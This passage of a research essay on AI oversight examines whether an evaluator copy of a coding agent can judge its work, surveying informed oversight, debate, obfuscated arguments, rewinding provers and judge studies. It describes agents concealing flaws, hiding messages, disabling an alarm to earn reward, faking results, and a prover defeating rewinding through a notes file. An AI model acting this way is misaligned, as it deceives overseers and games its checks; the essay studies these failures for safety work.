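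B is missing the erased cells, which are not in any model's weights. Even if B were an exact copy of A, it would probably fill the empty grid differently, since models usually choose their outputs partly at random. B could recover A's grid by replaying A's run with the same inputs and random choices, but it would have to redo all the work. It might not be able to replay a run that used live websites or other outside tools.

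In the second example, O is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. A standard one is SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 binary digits. A has to output a string y that equals O(111x) for some x, where 111x means three ones followed by x. Suppose x is 128 binary digits long. A picks an x at random, applies O once and outputs the result. B sees 256 digits that look random, and the only known way to check them is to try the possible values of x. There are 2¹²⁸ of those, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so trying them all at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years.

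B knows how SHA-256 works as well as A does. It lacks only the string A picked during the run, and training could not have taught either of them which string A would pick.

In both examples, A can solve the problem by giving B the full grid, or x, which lets B check the claim almost instantly. According to a comment on the Arbital entry, getting A to do this is easy, since B can refuse to reward any answer that comes without its justification. In the clinic case, the agent could attach the test it used for the night the clocks go back. If the fresh session had a test runner, it could run that test without trusting the agent.

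### When there is no short proof

Arbital's other two examples reverse the requirement. In one, A should output a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x, and the honest way to do this is to choose the string at random. In the other, A should produce pictures of cats with no hidden messages, but B cannot tell whether a picture contains one. B therefore has to give both kinds of picture the same score. If the score is high, B rewards hidden messages, and if it is low, B gives A no reason to make clean pictures.

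In these cases, x or the method for extracting the message is a short proof that an answer is bad, but no short proof can show that an answer is good. An agent that cheated therefore has no reason to reveal its proof, and an honest agent can't easily prove that it didn't cheat. Much of what the clinic company wants to know is like this. For example, one test can prove that two patients can book the same slot, but passing many tests doesn't prove that they can't. The commenter adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting the agent to give the arguments against its own work.

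In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of having the agent produce an explanation along with each action. The agent's reward is the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects that this fails when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. For example, suppose the overseer gives 10 points to a booking system that looks sound and 3 to one with a known double-booking fault, and an informative explanation earns 2. An agent with a faulty system gets 5 points if it explains the fault and 10 if it says nothing.

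Raising the bonus to 8 makes confession worth 11 points, more than silence earns. But the agent also chooses what to build, and the Arbital commenter warns that it will then choose actions that give it a lot to explain. A sound, simple system earns 10 points and perhaps a small bonus for its unremarkable explanation, so the faulty system with a full confession may now earn more.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tries a different incentive, a penalty large enough to compensate for the small chance of catching the agent. If cheating gains g points and the overseer catches it with probability p, the penalty must be larger than g/p. If x is 20 bits long and the overseer tests one x at random, it catches a cheat about once in a million attempts, so the penalty must be about a million times the gain. With 128 bits, it must be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ times the gain.

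Saunders assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the agent. He also assumes that the agent correctly understands how the reward works. This second assumption is demanding, because an agent may never receive a one-in-a-million penalty in training and so may have no chance to learn from it.

The overseer could also control the randomness. If B supplies the random string and A has to use it, B can confirm that A didn't construct its answer from a secret x. Arbital mentions making A act in a provably random way, but expresses doubt that this works for very different problems. This approach would not work for booking systems, which are valuable because of the choices the agent makes.

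The overseer could also give a low rating to anything it can't verify. This is safe but makes the agent less useful, because the agent would avoid actions that work for reasons it can't easily demonstrate. Judging by results would allow those actions, but it is less safe. For example, an agent that defends a computer network and is rewarded whenever the alarm stays silent can earn the reward by disabling the alarm.

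### Reading the policy's reasoning

Arbital's more general remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought process as well as its action, so that the overseer can use all the information the agent has. This would help even where no short proof exists. If A's thought process shows that it picked an x and computed O(111x), B can tell that the string is bad, whatever A says about it.

The entry adds that B would have to understand something about how A's mind works, because seeing a thought process is different from understanding it. An agent that has studied millions of records of network traffic may recognise an attack from a pattern that means nothing to an overseer looking at the same traffic. An evaluator copy has an advantage here because it has had the same training as the policy, so it may well react to the pattern in the same way. But it lacks what the policy learned during the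 run, which the company can supply only by giving it the record of the run.

Sometimes the company doesn't have the whole record, because part of it is hidden reasoning like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. If the provider lets a second session continue from that reasoning, an evaluator copy could use it, but the employee couldn't check the copy's account of it. Otherwise, the evaluator has only the policy's visible messages, its actions and the files it left. Those may be enough to run a test for the clock change, but they are much less useful for finding a flaw that the policy noticed and left out of its summary, since the flaw may appear only in the hidden reasoning.

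A readable record can still be too short. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) showed the same AI judge several versions of each finished agent run. It used seven models as judges and four benchmarks that test whether a judge can tell correct or safe behaviour from the alternative. One version merged several small operations into one composite action. Another showed only the result a sub-agent returned, not how it got there. A third replaced the early part of the run with a marker, which resembles compacting a long history but removes more than a compaction that leaves a summary.

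Of the verdicts they got right with the full record, the judges failed to reproduce 31.0% when operations were merged, 30.9% when a sub-agent's work was hidden, and 20.3% when the early history was missing. In those cases they gave either a wrong verdict or none, and the mix depended on their instructions. With merged operations, a judge that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. A judge that first had to cite its evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. An overseer should usually prefer the second judge, because someone who gets no verdict knows to look for the missing evidence.

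Sheshanarayana and Goli then had two of the judges redo the lost verdicts with different amounts of the record restored. The table shows how many verdicts became correct again.

| What the judge saw the second time | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentProcessBench | GPT-OSS-120B, AgentProcessBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ATBench | GPT-OSS-120B, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same shortened record | 22.5% | 24.6% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
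| Also the names and order of the hidden actions | 42.8% | 34.0% | 53.9% | 47.2% |
| Also the exact hidden part | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 73.6% |

Part of this pattern comes from the study's design. It counted only verdicts that were right the first time, some presumably by luck, so almost any change to the text would lose some. Restoring the exact record also gives the judge nearly the same text it had judged correctly, so high recovery is expected. In the top row, between a fifth and a third of the lost verdicts came back when the judge simply looked again. The differences between the rows are more informative, and they show that a list of the policy's actions was much less useful to the judges than the contents and results of those actions.

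The study also included a judge that could ask for the missing parts of the run. It still lost 25.0% of its correct verdicts when operations were merged and 23.6% when a sub-agent's work was hidden. So the clinic company can't rely on the evaluator to ask for what it needs. The fresh session may not have received anything showing that the agent changed how it stored time zones halfway through the run.

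### Tools and the state they act on

"Give the evaluator the same tools" can mean giving it the same kind of tools or giving it access to the particular database, login or running program that the agent used. If the company gave the fresh session a test runner like the agent's, the session could test the code, but it couldn't see whether the agent's trial bookings had produced duplicates without access to the agent's database. If the scaffold deletes that database when the agent finishes, the session would have to look before then. Likewise, it would have to use the agent's login before the login expires and inspect a program's memory before the program closes.

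*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on access to state. It includes 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications for agents that work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each application has a checking program that reads its internal state directly, for example from a browser's debugging interface or a saved spreadsheet. The system runs these programs on the same virtual computer after the agent stops. For some applications it first tries to save the work, so that the checks reflect what the agent did.

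On 120 finished tasks, Wei and colleagues compared the checking program and a model judge, both using the same checklist, with human annotators. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered, then scored each item from screenshots and could request more. The program agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and the model judge on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the program agreed with the humans 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. An agent has to pass every item to complete a task, and tasks have about seven items on average, so one misjudged item can reverse the verdict on a task.

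The model judge missed mistakes that look tiny on a screen. An agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones, or change a setting in a mostly closed panel. In programs with a lot of terminal output, the evidence had often scrolled out of view.

The program's advantage is less general than it looks, for two reasons. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins two particular boxes, so the comparison covers only tasks that suit a program. They also used a model's judgements to repair the programs. An AI evaluator and the checking program disagreed on 159 of 450 practice runs, and the program was wrong in 76 of those cases, 68 of which the system fixed. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with humans 85.2% of the time, only about six points more than the model judge.

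The study also doesn't show how well a model judge would have done if it could query the application's state itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests something similar by comparing judges that only read a record of the agent's run with judges that can search for information, inspect the environment and check the agent's steps themselves. The judges with tools averaged 0.13 higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The benchmark deliberately uses tasks whose records don't contain enough evidence to judge them, so tools would probably help less on ordinary tasks. But the clinic's fresh session also had to judge from a record with too little evidence.

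Some tools help a judge reason about evidence it already has. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract simple facts from the record of a run, then passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions holds. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the solver rejects the booking. A model judge that reads the whole record at once might overlook the one-day mismatch.

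Zhou and colleagues tested this against other judges on runs from seven agent models, always using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven models.

| Set of runs | Plain judge | Judge with a tidied record | Judge that can run Python | Judge with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 59.9% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (food delivery, travel and similar tasks) | 66.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
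| Deceivers (faked results) | 65.4% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Giving the judge Python worked little better on average than giving it a tidier version of the record. It did much worse in one case, where accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs in Agent-SafetyBench fell from 72.2% to 58.6%. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody checks the judge's scripts, so an unnoticed error in one can produce a wrong verdict.

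The accuracy figures are less reliable than they appear, because no human labelled the runs. The correct answers came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, one of which was also the judge's model. The solver's advantage may partly reflect agreement with similar models that read the same record carefully. The solver also worked only from that record, so if the agent had recorded a false price for the flight, the solver would have reasoned correctly from the false price.

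*Lean4Agent* (2026) shows a related weakness in judges that read a plan without running it. It compares GPT-5.5's judgments of agent workflow descriptions with those of a formal checker written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The two largely agreed on tasks about understanding research papers. On software tasks, where success depends on what happens when the code runs, GPT-5.5's verdicts agreed poorly with both the checker and the workflows' actual performance. Its verdicts tended to reflect what the descriptions stated explicitly but not which information would reach each step.

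### Sources the policy did not control

The more an evaluator learns from the policy's own record, the more the policy influences the verdict. Zhou and colleagues therefore have their solver ignore the agent's explanations and use only its actions and their results. Arbital instead proposes showing the overseer everything the agent thought. The agent's reasoning is a good guide to where the evaluator should look, but its actions and their results are better evidence of what happened.

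In the one-way function example, it doesn't matter that x comes from the agent, because B can apply O and see whether the result matches. The evaluator can safely accept any claim from the policy that it can check this way. The same is true of the clock-change test, once the session has read it and confirmed that it tries to book the same slot twice.

An evaluator needs other sources when the policy could easily produce the evidence without doing the work. Some agents in the Deceivers runs invented files or simulated successful results instead of admitting failure. When an agent writes a file and then reads it back, the contents appear in the record as a result, even though the agent wrote them. For the clinic, the company should keep the command log somewhere the agent can't edit. It should also install a fresh copy of the finished system with a new database, instead of examining only the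 copy the agent prepared.

The evaluator also needs a source other than the agent for any claim that something doesn't exist, such as "there are no known faults". Passing tests that the agent chose are weak evidence about cases it overlooked or decided to leave out. The clinic chain's original specification is a better starting point, because the agent didn't write it. If the evaluator drafts its own test cases from the specification before it opens the agent's notes, the notes can add cases but not remove any.

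## When can an evaluator with fewer resources still judge correctly?

A defender of copy-based evaluation can reply that the evaluator may not need the policy's compute, notes and tools. Checking work usually takes fewer resources than producing it, so a copy with a small share of the policy's resources might still judge correctly, even if step 2 of the parity argument is false.

### Checking and producing

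Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating is easier than producing, and they illustrate this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Suppose a courier has to visit 20 clinics and return to the first, using only certain roads. There are 19!/2 possible round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Known algorithms don't have to try them all, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of clinics. To check a proposed trip, someone only has to confirm that it includes every clinic once and that its 20 roads exist.

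Like the filled-in Sudoku grid, the trip is what complexity theorists call a certificate, a short proof that makes an answer easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers all have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and Leike and colleagues count this in favour of their assumption.

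The belief doesn't give the defender enough support, because it implies only that some problems are easier to check than to solve, and writing a booking system may not be one of them. As with double-booking, the short proof also works in only one direction. If the courier's manager claims that no such trip exists, nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm this in every case. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where the outcome is a single word. They say it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation of why no trip exists might have to go through an enormous number of cases.

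Many real tasks resemble the manager's claim. Whether a holiday destination is the best available depends on all the alternatives, and whether a new gene is safe to release into an ecosystem depends on its later effects. Leike and colleagues also discuss an agent that writes a fantasy novel. They would have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, all of which are simpler than writing the book. But these checks have to cover every aspect of the writing, because training can make any unassessed aspect worse.

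### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to judge claims that have no certificate. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each agent for winning. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a list of destinations, but if Alice names a poor one, Bob can win by naming a better one, so her best strategy is to start with the best.

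To estimate how much a weak judge could decide this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, the algorithm can solve the problems in P. If one agent proposes solutions for it to check, it can solve the problems in NP. If two agents debate for a polynomial number of turns and both play perfectly, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

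Counting the primes up to some large number is a problem in PSPACE. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
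| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a judge who could never count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ can still settle a dispute about them in about 100 rounds.

Bob does the hard part, because in every round he has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) steps to count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. Their theorem allows both debaters unlimited compute, but if Bob has too little, he can only guess, and Alice will usually get away with her false total.

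Debate needs the two debaters to be equally capable, but the judge can be much weaker than both. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used a judge that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits by itself and 88.9% when two debaters who saw the whole image chose which pixels to reveal. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, list three assumptions about the debaters: they have the right incentives, they have the same computational abilities, and one of them is truthful. The last assumption depends on lies being easier to refute than to get away with, which Shah and colleagues also require. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

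Using two copies of the same weights seems like a natural way to get equal debaters, and a copy is better suited to debating than to judging, but the debaters' configurations have to match too. If the clinic company has a fresh session debate the coding agent, the agent will have had four hours of testing and the session forty seconds. Both sides also need access to the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed, and the same may be true of claims that depend on the agent's trial database.

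### Obfuscated arguments

An honest debater can lose to a dishonest one of equal ability. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

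Their simplest illustration is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always tell which part of a range contained a factor could keep halving the range and factor the number in about 2,000 rounds. RSA encryption is secure only because factoring such numbers is so hard.

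The judge can't easily tell a dishonest argument with a hidden error from an honest one. The honest debater says that one of the opponent's steps must be wrong but can't say which, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the fast test works. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and the dishonest one contains a single error. A judge who checks one random step of the dishonest argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and has to check 500 steps for an even chance.

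Planting the error takes very little work. Barnes and Christiano describe a procedure in which the dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that would support the answer, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this sub-claim, then repeats the procedure on it. The dishonest debater never has to learn which sub-claims are false and only has to write the argument, while the honest debater has to search all of it for the error. The dishonest debater can therefore have a large advantage even when both debaters have the same weights and the same budget.

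Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that the test's proof is much easier to check than the claims about factors. They are more worried about ordinary questions, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they were studying. Honest arguments on those problems were also long, and two that they drafted reached about 30 steps each before the argument was half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step.

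In the clinic case, the agent could divide "no two patients can book the same slot" into a thousand claims, one for each sequence of actions a receptionist might take. A copy of the agent may recognise from its training that code like this tends to allow double-booking, but still not know which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust such an argument only if it is small enough to search, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

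### What the honest debater has to spend

The later paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate protocol meant to limit how much computation the honest debater needs. The debater who makes a claim must write out the whole argument for it, step by step. The opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, which is about 20 million operations for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The honest debater wins even if the other one has unlimited compute, so this guarantee doesn't require parity between the debaters. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

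The protocol saves human effort, but the honest debater still has to work through the full argument, and the theorem assumes that the debater can predict very accurately what a person would say about each step. The protocol also requires an argument of manageable length that a person could check step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may do computations for which no such argument exists. For the clinic company, the agent would have to justify every part of the booking system, and the evaluator copy would have to read it all, which it could not do in forty seconds.

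Human judgement is also inconsistent, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to judges who answer with some probability. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because it estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent disputes this estimate, only that question goes to human raters, and the first model wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw. The number of judgements does not grow with T, but it does depend on a value K, which measures how much small changes in people's answers can change the final conclusion. Even with K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, so this figure is not an estimate of what a practical version would need.

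*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a debate that the honest debater can win without finding the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error if she is right, and loses if she is wrong.

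Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each one a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. In a simplified version where the judge settles that sub-claim at once, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1. Her expected gain from the obfuscated argument is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and Bob didn't have to locate the error. In the full protocol, the debate continues into the chosen sub-claim, human judgement decides only the last round, and the rewards grow from round to round.

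The main theorem guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her gains from wrong answers small. Bob's strategy is a circuit that can call a system from Alice's class at every gate, and its size is proportional to

q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² / η²

Here q is the number of sub-claims at each level, d the number of levels, n the length of the question, and η the extra gain Bob is willing to let Alice have. With two sub-claims per level, the part that depends on q is 2 × 2⁶ = 128. With five, it is 5 × 2¹⁵ = 163,840. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but it is still a large multiple of hers. In the terms used for the clinic company, Bob is a scaffold around many calls to systems as strong as Alice. If Alice is herself a scaffolded agent, each call means running the whole agent. The theorem also shows only that a suitable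 Bob exists, so training would still have to find him.

The protocol is sure to reward Alice for a correct claim only if she can answer every sub-question correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

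If 40 of the 60 studies in a review found that a drug works, an opponent has to discredit ten of the 40 to remove the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited and the majority is always lost, so ρ = 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 10, the number of steps. The protocol needs less work than writing out the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it saves no work on such chains.

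If Alice's only efficient arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the safe side, because Bob can't tell an unstable honest argument from an obfuscated one. For software, they suggest that Alice supply enough overlapping tests that the case for her code still holds if any one of them is in doubt. The current version of the theorem, from July 2026, corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability.

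### Judging one system without a truthful rival

A developer may have no debater whose honesty it can rely on, so Chen and colleagues study proofs in which the verifier questions a single untrusted system, the prover. They treat human judgement or a database such as the web as an oracle, meaning a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. No efficient method works for every computation that uses an oracle, because if the conclusion depends on each answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

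Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They argue that people make mistakes when judging, so a conclusion that a few wrong answers could overturn doesn't mean much. Developers may be able to make a task more robust by rephrasing its questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

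Robustness lets the verifier rely on spot checks. Suppose the prover claims a false conclusion and lists the oracle answers that lead to it. More than a fraction ε of those answers must be false, because otherwise robustness would have kept the conclusion correct. If ε is 10% and the verifier checks 18 answers at random, the chance that all 18 are correct is at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on how many answers the prover used.

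The claim that a booking system has no double-booking fault fails this condition. Suppose the claim rests on 10,000 judgements about separate cases, and a single bad case makes it false. Then ε is below 1 in 10,000, and the formula calls for about 18,000 checks, which is more than checking every case.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient way to check robust computations, which relies on the developer controlling the machine that runs the model. The prover computes a long record of its work but doesn't send it, and the verifier asks for a few entries. If the prover heard all the questions in turn, it could adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. So the verifier saves the prover's state once the record is fixed, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Each answer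 can depend only on the saved state and one question, so the prover can't adjust it to fit the others.

Let n be the length of the input, m the length of the output and S the number of basic operations in the computation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier needs time proportional to n + m + 1/ε for each check and asks the oracle about 1/ε questions. It must also read the whole computation once in advance, which takes time proportional to n + m + S, but it can reuse the result for every later input. The honest prover's time is roughly proportional to the size of the computation. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited compute, and repeating the procedure makes this probability arbitrarily small.

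Guan and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of task as the debate experiment with handwritten digits. Their oracle classifies six random pixels of an image as looking like a given digit or not. The computation runs the oracle on many random views of one image and takes the majority answer. They ran it on 50 images with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views each, and allowed an error probability of about one in a trillion. The table gives medians for some of these sizes. Its last two columns give times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

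| Views | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (2⁸) | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 75 | 172 | 237 |
| About 1 million (2²⁰) | 76 | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| About 17 million (2²⁴) | 78 | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| About 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

Across all sizes, the median was about 76 questions, compared with up to 67 million for direct evaluation. This number hardly changed because the task was about equally robust at every size, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier needs enough checks, t, to make (1 − ε)ᵗ smaller than 2⁻⁴¹, which takes 80 checks when ε is 0.30 and 74 when it is 0.32.

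The verifier saved time only above roughly seven million views, because the experiment stored the classifier's answers in a table, where lookups take almost no time. If every question required running a large model or consulting a person, the verifier would save time on much smaller computations. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on the large tasks, but Guan and colleagues expect this ratio to shrink too when each oracle query takes longer.

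The paper acknowledges that its experiment shows little beyond how much work the verifier has to do. The experiment used images on which the majority answer was already fairly robust, so it doesn't show how many realistic tasks would be robust enough. The verifier could also have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The method is meant for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, and the experiment included neither kind.

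Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. Most long-running agents have such storage. If the clinic company questions its coding agent this way, and restores the model and its conversation after each question but not its files, the agent can write the first question into its notes file before answering. After the restore, it can read the question there and choose its second answer to fit.

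The same weakness affects cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their 2023 protocol. One side questions separate copies of the other, which makes it hard for a liar to keep its answers consistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can do this easily by querying the same language model with the earlier messages removed from its context. If the copies shared a notes file, they would no longer be independent.

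The evaluator can fix this by restoring everything the agent can read. Guan and colleagues mention running the prover in a virtual machine and letting the verifier save the machine's whole state, which would include the notes file, the test database and any running programs. They ignore the resources needed to save and restore the prover, but the protocol restores it before every question, and for a real model each restore means copying its state. But if the agent can write to an online calendar, message another agent or read a clock outside the machine, the restored agent can find traces of earlier questions there. The clinic company would have to cut those connections before questioning the agent, and some of the agent's work on the booking system may depend on them.

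## If the evaluator shares every part, does it match the policy?

Suppose the clinic company pays to give the evaluator the agent's weights and scaffold, four hours of compute, the test runner, the trial database and the whole record of the run. The two systems now have the same configured capability, meaning they can do the same set of tasks. But the agent has to write a booking system, while the evaluator has to decide whether that system is sound. Identical systems would be equally good at writing and equally good at judging, but both could be much better at one than the other.

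### Producing, recognising and explaining

Saunders and colleagues measured this difference within a single model in 2022. They compared its ability to produce an answer, to tell whether an answer is flawed, and to write a critique that states the flaw and that a person finds valid. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is about a king, and the model describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, but the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. A model could rate that answer as probably flawed and still be unable to write that the answer should mention the game.

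Saunders and colleagues put the three abilities on one scale by sampling two answers to each question and measuring the quality of the answer each method chose. The baseline is the average quality of a single answer. For recognition, the model scores both answers for flaws and keeps the one it scores better. For critique, the model criticises both answers, a person rates the criticisms, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism is chosen.

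For example, suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. If two attempts are independent, both are right 16% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time, so always choosing the right answer when there is one would give 64% accuracy. If the model's own scores pick the right answer in three out of four pairs with one right answer, accuracy is 16 + 36 = 52%, and recognition is 12 points ahead of production. If its critiques lead to the right answer in two out of three of those pairs, accuracy is 16 + 32 = 48%, and critique is 4 points behind recognition.

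In the real experiments, recognition and critique both beat production wherever the model could do the task at all. Selecting answers by the model's scores worked better than selecting them by its critiques on summaries and logic puzzles, but worse on six-digit addition and a reading test. The gap on summaries did not shrink as models grew, which Saunders and colleagues took as a sign that larger models still have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques.

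Neither comparison is quite fair. A person or a hand-written checker threw out invalid critiques, so the model could score well on critiques by guessing. The flaw scores may respond to clues such as writing style, which can suggest that a flaw is likely without showing what it is. Still, people who saw the critiques found the planted flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone.

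Those models are old, but stronger ones show similar gaps. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps. Each model then marked its own proofs, and all three were right about a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. The paper concludes that verifying tends to be easier than solving, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that marks every step as correct agrees with the mathematicians on exactly the steps it wrote correctly, so its marking score equals its solving score without any checking. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to marking every step as correct.

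*UQ* (2025), which tests models on questions that nobody has solved, reports that accuracy at validating answers rises faster than accuracy at producing them. It also found that better answerers are not always better validators across model families. For example, OpenAI's o3 was a stronger validator than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models recognise a true statement better than they produce it only when training has covered the fact to a certain degree. It also cites cases elsewhere in which models produce answers better than they verify them.

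Yang and Wang (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a solvable problem and a version with one detail changed to make it impossible, such as a load greater than the beam could carry. They gave both to 14 models without any warning, and each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 but rejected only 7 of the 30. Across all 14 models, better solvers tended to reject more impossible problems (rank correlation 0.70), so solving ability is some guide to checking ability, but a poor one for models of middling strength.

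Together, three of the newer models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a repaired version of the problem, but still gave the verdict "solved". Six of these replies disclosed the repair in the answer's reason field, and the other five disclosed it only in the surrounding prose. A company that reads only the verdict would miss the flaw.

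Omissions, such as a booking system's failure to handle the night the clocks go back, are especially hard to catch. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave judges with up to 26 billion parameters worked solutions with one necessary calculation deleted. The judges passed 78% to 99% of these solutions, and they flagged at most 3.3% of intact ones. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. The paper's explanation is that an invented fact is visible on the page, while a judge can find a gap only by working out what the solution should have contained. Judging a solution for omissions may therefore require much of the ability needed to produce it.

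### The fit of the scaffold

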